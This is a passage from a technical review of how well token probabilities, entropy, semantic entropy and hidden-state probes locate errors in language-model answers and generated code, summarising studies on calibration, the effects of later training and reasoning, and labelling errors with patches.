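A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even to a question it usually answers correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as a message written in a child's voice. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers that were now wrong, 10% to 40% still fell on the confident side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The study excludes falsehoods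 that a model repeats consistently, which may well score as even more certain.

The words after a wrong word can have high probabilities, just as the later tokens of the wrong word can. For example, a model might name the wrong designer for a bridge, "Anna Keller, a Swiss engineer who trained in Zurich". "Anna" may have a low probability, but the surname is likely after "Anna", and the nationality and city are likely after the full name. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this effect in model responses where annotators had marked the false or unsupported passages. They recomputed the token scores for one Mistral and three Llama 2 models. For the first token of a marked passage, entropy reached an AUC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, every score they tried had an AUC only slightly above 0.5.

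The marked passages had a median length of six to eight tokens. If the first token in a seven-token passage has an AUC of 0.8 and the other six have 0.5, the average is 0.54, which makes the score look almost useless. The score is more useful to a reader than that average suggests, because one flag at the start of a false passage is enough to draw attention to it. But if the first token isn't flagged, the scores on the later tokens are unlikely to help, and Snel and Oh found that the signal on the first token varied widely between responses.

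Omitted text has no token probabilities to flag. For example, a summary of a medicine leaflet might leave out the warning against driving, while everything it includes is correct and probable. A word missing from a transcript also leaves nothing to flag, but it is still on the recording. A summary has no comparable record of what it should contain, because summaries are meant to leave things out.

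Other errors are not in any single word. If a user asks why a council rejected a bridge that it actually approved, the model may reply that members objected to the cost. Each word of that reply is likely given the question, because a token's probability is conditioned on the whole prompt, including its mistakes. Faulty reasoning can be just as hard to locate. If a task calls for a price before tax in euros, and the model converts the price with tax at the right rate, neither the figures nor the arithmetic will look unusual. The mistake is in the plan, and each step the model took to carry it out may have had a high probability.

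### What later training does to the number

In the first of several training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Researchers call the result a base model. This training penalises misplaced confidence. If a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, it can reduce its penalty by lowering those probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the same pressure calibrates a base model over meanings, as long as the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts to write. In more than 650 tests of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, nearly all the base models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated, including small ones.

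Developers then usually train the model further, for example on people's preferences between answers. According to Yeom and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training and substantially worse after preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues later compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also had preference training was not. They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that agreed, so their result is only indirect evidence about token probabilities.

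In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) calculated the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama models by raising e to the average entropy per token. Instruction and preference training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. The number also tended to fall as a response went on, even in base models, so later words look more certain whether or not they are right.

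This narrowing helps a reviewer because a model that nearly always picks the same synonym will draw fewer flags for its wording. But wrong answers also gain probability. In one of Simhi and colleagues' tests, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A threshold that suits one version of a model may therefore miss many errors in another.

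Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often get another kind of training, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. A model can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on one correct response, and it gets no extra reward for leaving some probability on other responses in case that one is wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that such a reward does not produce calibration and that developers have to train for it separately.

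Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, applied this training to Qwen3 8B with its separate thinking mode switched off. On one set of competition problems, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. These are the averages over five sets of maths problems, with confidence computed from the token probabilities:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
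| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

The calibration error fell, but Ma and colleagues warn that this can happen just because accuracy rises. Their overconfidence measure, which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, went up. The scores also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, except on the programming tests. On all three of those, the AUC, which measures this ranking, rose, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

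Prompting a model to reason before it answers can make its token probabilities worse at identifying errors, even without further training. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On a set of difficult science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUC of the answer token's probability from 0.86 to 0.77. The AUC also fell on two other sets of questions, and on all three for a model built for reasoning. The model writes its answer after reasoning that already points to one, so the answer gets a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Errors on the science questions also became four times rarer, which makes it even harder to flag them without flagging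 many correct answers too.

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), token probabilities were 3% to 20% higher in the final answer than in the reasoning before it. A reviewer who sees flags only on the final answer is looking at the part where the model appears most certain.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that turning on Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode reversed what the answer's log-probability predicted. A higher log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong answer with reasoning on. With reasoning on, a reviewer who checked the least probable answers first would therefore have started with the ones more likely to be correct. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports correlations between mean log-probability and accuracy of −0.857,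 −0.803, −0.008 and 0.589 on four sets of results. Because the relationship varies this much, reviewers cannot assume that either high or low scores indicate likely errors without testing the score on their own task.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty fell in a similar way along right and wrong chains of reasoning, except in certain stretches. In maths and logic, the shape of the whole uncertainty curve strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct. This can help reviewers judge a whole answer, but it doesn't identify which word is wrong.

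### Larger models and confident errors

Yeom and colleagues' study, published in May 2026, gives some reason to doubt that these problems will fade as models improve. They asked each of nine instruction-trained Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short factual questions. The models had between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters and always wrote the most likely token. For each question, they listed the tokens that could begin an accepted answer and added up the probabilities the model gave those tokens at its first step. If the total was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong, they called the case a commitment failure.

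Here are the results for six of the models, with shares of all wrong answers in brackets:

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
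| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

The larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were commitment failures, which Yeom and colleagues describe as cases where the model misfires despite knowing the answer. That description is too strong for most of them. In about 80%, the model's first token matched an accepted answer but the rest did not, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was close to "Adam Smith".

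The last column is stricter and counts only errors where the model gave a correct beginning a probability of at least 0.2 but wrote a different one. These make up 3% to 10% of all errors, and their share grows with model size, partly because larger models make fewer errors overall. Their number fell slightly between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, for example, from 178 to 170.

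The most important figure for flagging is the wrong token's probability in those strict cases. On average, it rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models of similar sizes, it stayed near 0.30. The increase therefore seems to come from instruction training combined with size, and it would put many of these errors above a threshold of 0.5. In small and base models, the wrong token often had the higher probability because the right answer's probability was split among several spellings, as with Saint Basil's. In the largest instruction-trained models, nearly all of the right answer's probability was on one spelling, and a wrong token still had more.

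Yeom and colleagues also asked the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer 500 questions in full sentences, and located the step where the answer itself began. Entropy tended to peak around there, but the single highest-entropy token was at that exact step in only 20% of responses and within one step of it in 32%, so a reader who checked the highest-entropy token would usually be looking at some other word. The probability of the token the model wrote was little better as a sign of error, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.62 at every step near the answer.

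The study tested only open models because outsiders cannot get the full first-token probabilities of closed ones. It is evidence that scale alone did not eliminate confident errors in models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but it leaves open whether the same is true of the strongest current systems.

### Checking a flagged word

A flag is only useful if the reviewer can find out whether the word is right. Someone correcting a transcript can usually check a flagged word by replaying a few seconds of audio. A flagged date in a model's answer has no recording to check against, so the reviewer has to find a source and decide whether to trust it. Sometimes the reviewer also has to work out what caused the flag, since a low probability may reflect uncertainty about the date, its format or how the sentence would continue.

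The time each check takes affects how many false flags a reviewer can tolerate. Suppose replaying a word takes five seconds and looking up a fact takes three minutes (both figures are invented). At 20% precision, a reviewer needs an average of five checks to find one error, which would take 25 seconds for a transcript and 15 minutes for an answer. Flags that are precise enough for transcription could therefore take too long to check in factual text, even if the scores ranked errors equally well in both.

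Unflagged errors are also easier to catch in a transcript than in open-ended text. A transcriber who listens to the whole recording while reading will hear many of them, but someone who reads a whole answer from a language model has nothing to compare it with unless it summarises a document they have.

### Short answers and extracted fields

Transcription and open-ended text are less different than they may seem, because modern recognisers also generate text. Whisper's decoder writes token by token, as a language model does, so its later tokens depend on its earlier ones, including any mistakes. It also sometimes outputs text that nobody spoke. A recording can also allow more than one wording, since "OK" and "okay" sound the same, as do "twenty" and "20".

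From the other direction, some language-model outputs come close to having one right wording. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter. Nakkiran and colleagues treat this as the case where calibration of the next token is meaningful, because one token holds the whole response. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, chose multiple-choice questions for that reason. They tested 14 chat models on five sets of questions and recorded the probability of the answer letter:

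| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But the more accurate models' probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.83. GPT-4 Turbo's AUC is near the top of the range that Kuhn and colleagues found for speech recognisers. The models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without reasoning first.

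Extracting fields is even closer to transcription. When a model copies an invoice number from a scanned page, the page determines the correct answer, just as a recording determines the correct word, so the model's uncertainty about a digit is uncertainty about whether it is correct. The reviewer can also check the number against the page. Some answers can still be written in more than one way, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", as Liang and colleagues point out, but requiring a specific format can remove most of this variation.

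When an answer has only one correct wording, synonyms no longer cause false flags, but confident errors can still occur. Yeom and colleagues found their commitment failures in answers of one to three tokens, and Cheng and colleagues measured the drop in AUC on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities are therefore most likely to help where the answer is short, the model gives it without long reasoning, and both the model and the reviewer have the document that settles it.

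## How well token signals locate errors in answers and code

Some studies of how well token signals find errors in answers and code label a whole answer or program as right or wrong, while others label single claims, lines or tokens. Whole-answer labels can show whether a score picks out the answers worth checking, but labels inside the text are needed to show whether a flag would fall on the mistake itself. Researchers have tested some token-scoring methods only against whole-answer labels, which is the easier test.

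### Reading the score at the answer

A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply with a full sentence, but only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Averaging over the sentence mixes that word's score with many others. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps to use only the scores of what they call exact answer tokens, the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct.

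They let Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely, labelled most answers by comparing them automatically with the known ones, and used a language model to find the exact answer in the text. Besides token scores, they tested probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model at one token (its hidden state) and predicts whether the answer is wrong. Unlike a token probability, it needs labelled examples to learn from. These are the AUCs for the two instruction-trained models:

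| Score | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the reply | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Using only the tokens of the exact answer raised the token score's AUC by 0.05 to 0.20, and the probes did better still. On a test of gender stereotypes, however, the token score's AUC stayed between 0.53 and 0.61 whichever tokens Orgad and colleagues used, while the probes reached 0.92 and 0.93. A model may give stereotyped answers high probability, in which case a token score would do little to reveal the errors.

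Reading the score in the right place doesn't guarantee a useful signal on other models. Yeom and colleagues found low AUCs near the answer for a newer Qwen model. Orgad and colleagues also needed a separate language model to find the answer before they could use the token score to judge whether it was right. An interface would need similar help to identify which words count as answers in a long text with dozens of factual statements.

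### Removing doubt about wording

Another way to improve a token score is to ignore the alternatives that don't bear on the facts. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three things a model can be unsure of when it picks a word: which claim to make next, how to phrase it, and what the facts are. Only doubt about the facts suggests an error. Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to isolate it:

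CCP of a word = probability of candidates that agree with it / probability of candidates that agree with it or contradict it

The candidates are the most likely words at that position, including the one the model wrote. A natural language inference (NLI) model sorts them by judging whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Synonyms count as agreeing, so they no longer lower the score. Candidates that would begin a different claim neither agree nor contradict, so the fraction excludes them.

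In the council summary, "postponed" had a probability of 0.35. Suppose "delayed" had 0.30, "deferred" 0.20 and "approved" 0.05, and the remaining 0.10 belonged to words that would begin a different claim. The CCP of "postponed" is then 0.85/0.90, or 0.94. Suppose also that a biography says someone studied "painting", again with a probability of 0.35, while "acting" had 0.30, "sculpture" 0.20, "music" 0.05 and unrelated continuations 0.10. The CCP of "painting" is then 0.35/0.90, or 0.39. A threshold of 0.5 flags both words when applied to raw probability, but only "painting" when applied to CCP.

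The method scores a claim's uncertainty as 1 minus the product of its words' CCPs. This brings back the length problem, since each added word with a CCP below 1 raises the uncertainty. A claim of ten words with a CCP of 0.95 each gets an uncertainty of 0.40.

A word's CCP is never lower than its raw probability, because the top of the fraction includes that probability and the bottom cannot exceed 1. At a fixed threshold, CCP can therefore remove flags from words but can't add any. This can reduce false flags, but it doesn't help a reviewer find errors the model rated as highly probable. For example, if a model gives the wrong notice period of "30" days a probability of 0.95, its CCP is at least 0.95 too.

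The method also needs the alternatives and an NLI model that judges them correctly. In a 2026 review of the field, Liang and colleagues place CCP between scoring a whole response, which is often too coarse to judge correctness, and scoring single tokens, which are too small to carry a meaning. They describe estimators based on the model's probabilities as the usual baselines that newer methods try to beat.

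Semantic entropy applies a similar idea to whole answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a natural language inference (NLI) model predicts that each follows from the other. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

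Suppose a model has three ways to phrase one answer, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropy over wordings is

0.40 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 1.05 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.08 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. All three phrasings fall into one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy over meanings is 0. If the third phrasing gave a different answer instead, the entropy over wordings would still be 1.08, but the groups would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and the semantic entropy would be 0.56.

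*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) includes a comparison on Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. These are the AUCs for telling right answers from wrong ones on five sets of questions:

| Score | Trivia | Encyclopedia passages | Search queries | Arithmetic | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over wordings | 0.758 | 0.719 | 0.715 | 0.835 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.724 | 0.841 | 0.842 |
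| Semantic entropy from counts alone | 0.788 | 0.755 | 0.726 | 0.845 | 0.840 |

The uncertainty on each figure is 0.02 to 0.03, so only the gain on biomedical questions is clearly larger than the noise. The method in the last row ignores the token probabilities and uses only the share of samples in each group, yet it matches the weighted version to within 0.005 everywhere. In this comparison, checking whether repeated answers agreed helped, and the token probabilities added almost nothing.

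The grouping step can go wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes such methods as having two parts, one that compares the answers in pairs and one that turns the comparisons into a single score. If the first part treats "9 May" and "5 May" as equivalent, the score will show no uncertainty about the date.

Entropy is harder to estimate for long responses. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) estimates entropy over wordings by sampling ten responses and counting how often each occurs. Ten paragraph-long responses will usually all differ, so the estimate will be the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, whatever the question. Grouping responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does, helps only if some of them mean exactly the same thing. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) lists a later method designed to fix semantic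 entropy's failures on long responses.

Even when semantic entropy works, it gives one number for a whole question and doesn't show which words are wrong. To use it on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues broke the text into claims, had a model write questions about each claim, and sampled new answers to those questions. This locates errors to within a claim, but it takes many extra model calls for every paragraph.

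In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to separate the kinds of doubt without grouping answers. They make small random changes to a model's weights and compare the altered copies' predictions at each token. If every copy divides its probability equally between "delayed" and "postponed", each copy's entropy is 0.69, as is the entropy of their average distribution, and the doubt is only about which word to use. If half the copies put all their probability on "painting" and the other half on "acting", the average distribution still has an entropy of 0.69, but each copy's own entropy is 0. Zhang and colleagues subtract the copies' average entropy from the entropy of the average distribution and call the result epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the model has learned. They report that it identified wrong solutions better than other confidence scores on three sets of maths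 problems. But they add it up over all the tokens to judge the whole solution, so their results don't show a reviewer which step is wrong.

### Probes that mark false names

Probes can give every token a score, as entropy does, but they are trained to predict errors. The main difficulty is getting labels for specific tokens in the text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses long factual responses annotated by a labelling system. The system picked out names of people, organisations and places, along with dates and citations, then searched for evidence and labelled each item as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. Some fact-checking systems break the text into reworded claims, which would have lost the link between each label and its tokens.

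The study trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B, and they did significantly better than baselines that included token entropy, both on AUC and on the share of errors caught at a fixed rate of false flags. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares its probes with similar baselines: token entropy, the probability of the token the model wrote, semantic entropy, and asking the model to review its own sentences. So by 2025, plain token signals had become the baseline that probes were expected to outperform, much as Liang and colleagues describe.

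A probe's precision falls when false names are rare, as any flag's does. The way a study counts tokens can also make a detector look better or worse than it would to a reader. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures recall as the share of wrong tokens the detector marks. A detector that marks only the first token of every seven-token error would have a recall of 14%, although a reviewer would see a flag on every error. A detector that marks all of one long error but misses three short ones can score well.

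Probes learn from particular examples, a weakness that token probabilities don't share. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task carried over only to tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, it did no better than token scores and sometimes did worse. So a probe trained on false names in biographies may be of little use for checking a summary or a calculation.

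### Patches as labels for code

Code offers a more objective way to label errors. Tests show whether a program works, and the changes needed to fix a broken one show where it was wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, used this labeling method to compare several signals on the same programs.

Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write functions for problems from four benchmarks. GPT-4o passed all the tests on 46% of the problems and Qwen on 34%. Two stronger models then tried to repair each failed program with as few changes as possible, using details of the failed tests and, where available, a correct solution. Gros and Devanbu compared the smallest repair that passed every test with the original program. They labelled a token as wrong if the repair changed or removed it, or inserted something directly before it. Because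 of the last rule, the token after a missing statement is labelled as wrong, so the code labels cover omissions, which speech-recognition studies have to leave out.

Their main measure is the Brier skill score, which rewards both good calibration and good ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a line is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The skill score compares this with a forecaster that always states the overall share of correct lines, p:

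reference = p × (1 − p)

skill = (reference − Brier score) / reference

 

Suppose eight of ten lines are correct. Giving every line the average, 0.8, produces the reference Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a method gives each correct line a probability of 0.9 and each wrong line 0.4, each correct line contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong line (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. The method's Brier score is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.04, and its skill is (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.75. A method that gives every line 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.196 and a skill of −0.23, which is worse than always giving the average. Gros and Devanbu note that forecasters in other fields conventionally look for a skill above 0.05.

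They compared five signals. The first row of the table below uses the lowest token probability in each line. For repeated sampling, the model wrote five more versions of the program, and a token that survived in three of the five scored 0.6. For self-review, the model read its own program and stated a probability for each line. The probes read the program through a Qwen model with either 0.5 or 7 billion parameters, which makes them usable even when the model that wrote the code is closed. These are the results for lines, with the skill given before and after a rescaling that adjusts the probabilities on labelled examples:

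| Signal | GPT-4o: AUC | Skill | Rescaled | Qwen: AUC | Skill | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.55 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Self-review | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.71 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Small probe | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Larger probe | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

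Token probability came last on every measure. Rescaling removed its overconfidence but left it with almost no predictive skill, because the scores hardly separated the lines that needed changes from the others. The AUC was 0.52 for single tokens of Qwen's code.

The probes' lead is less secure than the table suggests. The data mix working and failed programs from benchmarks of very different difficulty. The patch sizes imply that repairs changed about 2% of GPT-4o's tokens on HumanEval+, a set of short functions, but nearly half on RepoCod, which takes its tasks from real software projects. A probe can therefore gain a good deal by recognising a hard problem or a failed program, without knowing which line is at fault. When Gros and Devanbu trained the probes on three benchmarks and tested them on the fourth, performance fell sharply. These are the AUCs for lines of GPT-4o's code on the easiest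 and the most realistic benchmark:

| Signal | HumanEval+ | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Self-review | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Small probe, trained on the other benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The HumanEval+ column is based on only 24 failed programs, so its exact values are unreliable. On RepoCod, repeated sampling was clearly the best method, with a rescaled skill of 0.19 compared with 0.04 for token probability. Repeated sampling requires no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed to write the program.

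### Entropy where programs go wrong

Token signals in code look much more promising in other studies. In *AdaDec*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for where each failed program first differed from a correct one. They had DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B attempt the 164 problems in HumanEval and compared the structure of its failed programs with the reference solutions, ignoring names and comments. A person then confirmed the earliest real difference, such as ">" where the reference had ">=".

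They found 46 such points, where the median entropy was 1.26, compared with 0.03 at the other 2,889 steps. In the cases they examined, the right token was usually the one the model ranked second or third most likely. About 87% of the departures came at the start of a line, where the next token determines what kind of statement follows.

Despite that large difference, entropy is an imprecise flag for departures, because only about one step in 64 was a departure. A threshold of 1.2 would catch just over half of them, say 24. On correct solutions, the same model's entropy exceeded 1.2 at fewer than 10% of steps. If it did so at 5% of the other steps here, it would produce 144 false flags, and only 14% of all flagged steps would be departures.

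At some high-entropy steps, the choice of token matters. A system built by He and colleagues pauses at high-entropy steps, looks ahead along several candidate tokens and picks the most promising. It paused at an average of 6.75% of steps and raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 20.9 percentage points. A program can check many harmless alternatives to find one that matters, but a person reviewing the code has less patience for this.

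Much of the gap between this result and Gros and Devanbu's comes from how each study labels errors. He and colleagues label one token per program, the first that departs from the reference. Gros and Devanbu label every token that the repair changes, and model-written repairs changed an average of 74 tokens in GPT-4o's failed programs. If a model writes "return" where the program needs a loop, "return" may have high entropy, but the rest of the statement is predictable once "return" is there. Snel and Oh found the same pattern in false passages of ordinary text.

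*Code Is More Than Text* (2026), from June 2026, starts from the idea that a program's correctness depends on a few decisive tokens. It therefore scores a program by the average of its five highest token entropies, so that the many predictable tokens don't dilute them. The AUCs below are averages over four benchmarks:

| Model | Mean entropy | Five highest entropies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.657 | 0.728 |
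| Qwen3 32B | 0.504 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.623 | 0.688 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.483 | 0.588 |
| Devstral Small | 0.547 | 0.673 |

For every model, the five highest token entropies predicted whether a program was correct better than the mean entropy did, but the AUC was still below 0.6 for two of the five models. Running the program on tests the model had written worked better, with averages of 0.738 to 0.764. Entropy in comments was misleading. For Qwen3 14B, the five highest entropies among comment tokens had an AUC of 0.375, which means that programs with higher entropy in their comments were more often correct.

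The labels here show only whether the whole program passed its tests. A program that contains several uncertain decisions is more likely to fail, but that doesn't mean any of the five tokens needs fixing.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that uncertain tokens are the informative ones. One of its probes for Qwen3-Coder used only the hidden state at the last token of the code, and predicted with an AUC of 0.903 whether the program would pass. A larger probe that used the hidden states at many tokens did worse, with an AUC of 0.877 when it was given the high-entropy tokens and 0.896 when it was given the low-entropy ones.

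But this experiment uses entropy only to choose which hidden states the probe receives. The label is again pass or fail for the whole program, and the last hidden state can already reflect everything the model wrote before it. Selecting uncertain positions didn't improve the prediction, but the experiment doesn't test whether the wrong tokens are uncertain.

The cut-offs also differ from those in the other studies. Klassert divides entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, his low-entropy limit of 0.33 corresponds to 3.9 nats. Three quarters of the departures that He and colleagues found had an entropy of 2.01 or less, so most of them would count as low-entropy under that limit.

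These findings are compatible. The token where a program first goes wrong tends to have high entropy, but most high-entropy tokens are harmless, and most of the tokens that a repair changes come after the first mistake. Programs with a few very uncertain tokens fail more often, but a probe of the model's state at the end can predict failure better than token uncertainty can.

Token scores are more useful when the reviewer already knows that a program is wrong and only needs to find the fault. Huang and Nishikino (2025), in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, ranked the lines of failed programs by their average token uncertainty and measured the share of all faulty tokens that fell in the top three lines:

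| Task | Code Llama 34B | StarCoder2 15B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code to new requirements | 56% | 51% | 56% |
| Repairing bugs | 50% | 36% | 47% |
| Translating between programming languages | 15% | 15% | 15% |

This simple ranking matched or beat an ordinary probe in most comparisons on editing and repair, probably because the probe had few training examples, all in Python, while the repair task was in Java. The ranking did poorly on translation, where the framework's own probe, which first learns from a large body of unlabelled code, reached 33% to 42%.

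The table has no random baseline, and random guesses can do well on short programs. Klassert used a probe to rank the lines of failed programs and checked whether the top three included at least one faulty line. They did for 81% of Qwen3-Coder's programs, compared with 59% in random order, and for 71% of those by GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, compared with 38% in random order.

Klassert's results also show why it helps to know that a program has failed. In one set of GPT-OSS-20B programs, most of them correct, only 0.27% of lines were faulty, and a probe had an AUC of 0.74 but an F1 score of only 0.05. On failed programs alone, the AUC fell slightly to 0.70, but the F1 score rose to 0.40. The F1 score rose partly because Klassert chose the threshold afterwards, but mainly because faulty lines were more common.

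### What the labels leave out

A mistake in a program often has more than one repair. If an invoice function leaves out the tax, a programmer could add it where the function computes the subtotal or where it returns the total. A patch marks only one of these places, so a flag on the other counts as false even if it would have led the programmer to the fault. Gros and Devanbu acknowledge that their patches are only approximately minimal. On RepoCod, repairs written by models changed 28% of the tokens in GPT-4o's failed programs, while labels based on a reference solution marked 64%. The two figures come from different groups of programs, but the gap suggests how much the label depends on the chosen repair.

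Gros and Devanbu's data may leave out the hardest failures. GPT-4o failed 694 times on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, and they found a repair for only 293 of those programs. They had to discard the other 401 because, without a repair, nothing showed where the errors were.

Labels from a language model can themselves be wrong. Huang and Nishikino had GPT-4o mark the faulty lines in several datasets and then try to fix them. For Code Llama's translations, the fix failed in 60 of 136 cases. They checked 14 of those by hand and judged that GPT-4o had marked the wrong lines in two. For factual answers, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* examines how mistakes by automated judges affect comparisons between uncertainty scores. Claims in text can also be hard to label because a search for evidence may neither confirm nor refute them.

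Most of the models in these tests are small or old. Orgad and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the open models in *Code Is More Than Text* have 14 to 32 billion. Gros and Devanbu describe GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder as not quite at the frontier even in 2025. The programs they studied are single functions that a model wrote in one attempt. When a coding agent runs tests and repairs its own failures before anyone reads the code, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones the tests did not catch.

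## Ranking whole outputs for review, and what deployed tools show

Token scores can also help reviewers choose which answers, documents or fields to check. The scores only have to rank items with errors ahead of items without them. They don't have to identify the wrong word, because the reviewer reads the whole item.

### One score for a whole output

Ranking outputs requires a single score for each one, but an output of 50 tokens has 50 probabilities. The usual scores are the mean log-probability, the lowest token probability and, for short answers, the probability of the answer token alone.

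Multiplying the token probabilities would penalise long outputs, just as it penalises long words. Scoring each output by its lowest token probability also penalises long outputs. If one token in a hundred scores below 0.3 by chance, about 5% of five-token outputs will contain such a token, compared with about 40% of 50-token outputs.

Averaging over the tokens can reverse the length bias. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) scored translations, summaries and maths answers by Llama 3.1 8B. Longer outputs looked less certain by total probability but more certain by the per-token averages. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so for translations the trend was a bias. The paper's remedy is to fit a straight line to the scores by length and subtract it, so that a 60-token translation looks doubtful only if its score is poor for that length. Longer maths answers,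 however, were wrong more often, and longer summaries were slightly better. For these two tasks, the method adds the real trend back, which requires some outputs of known quality.

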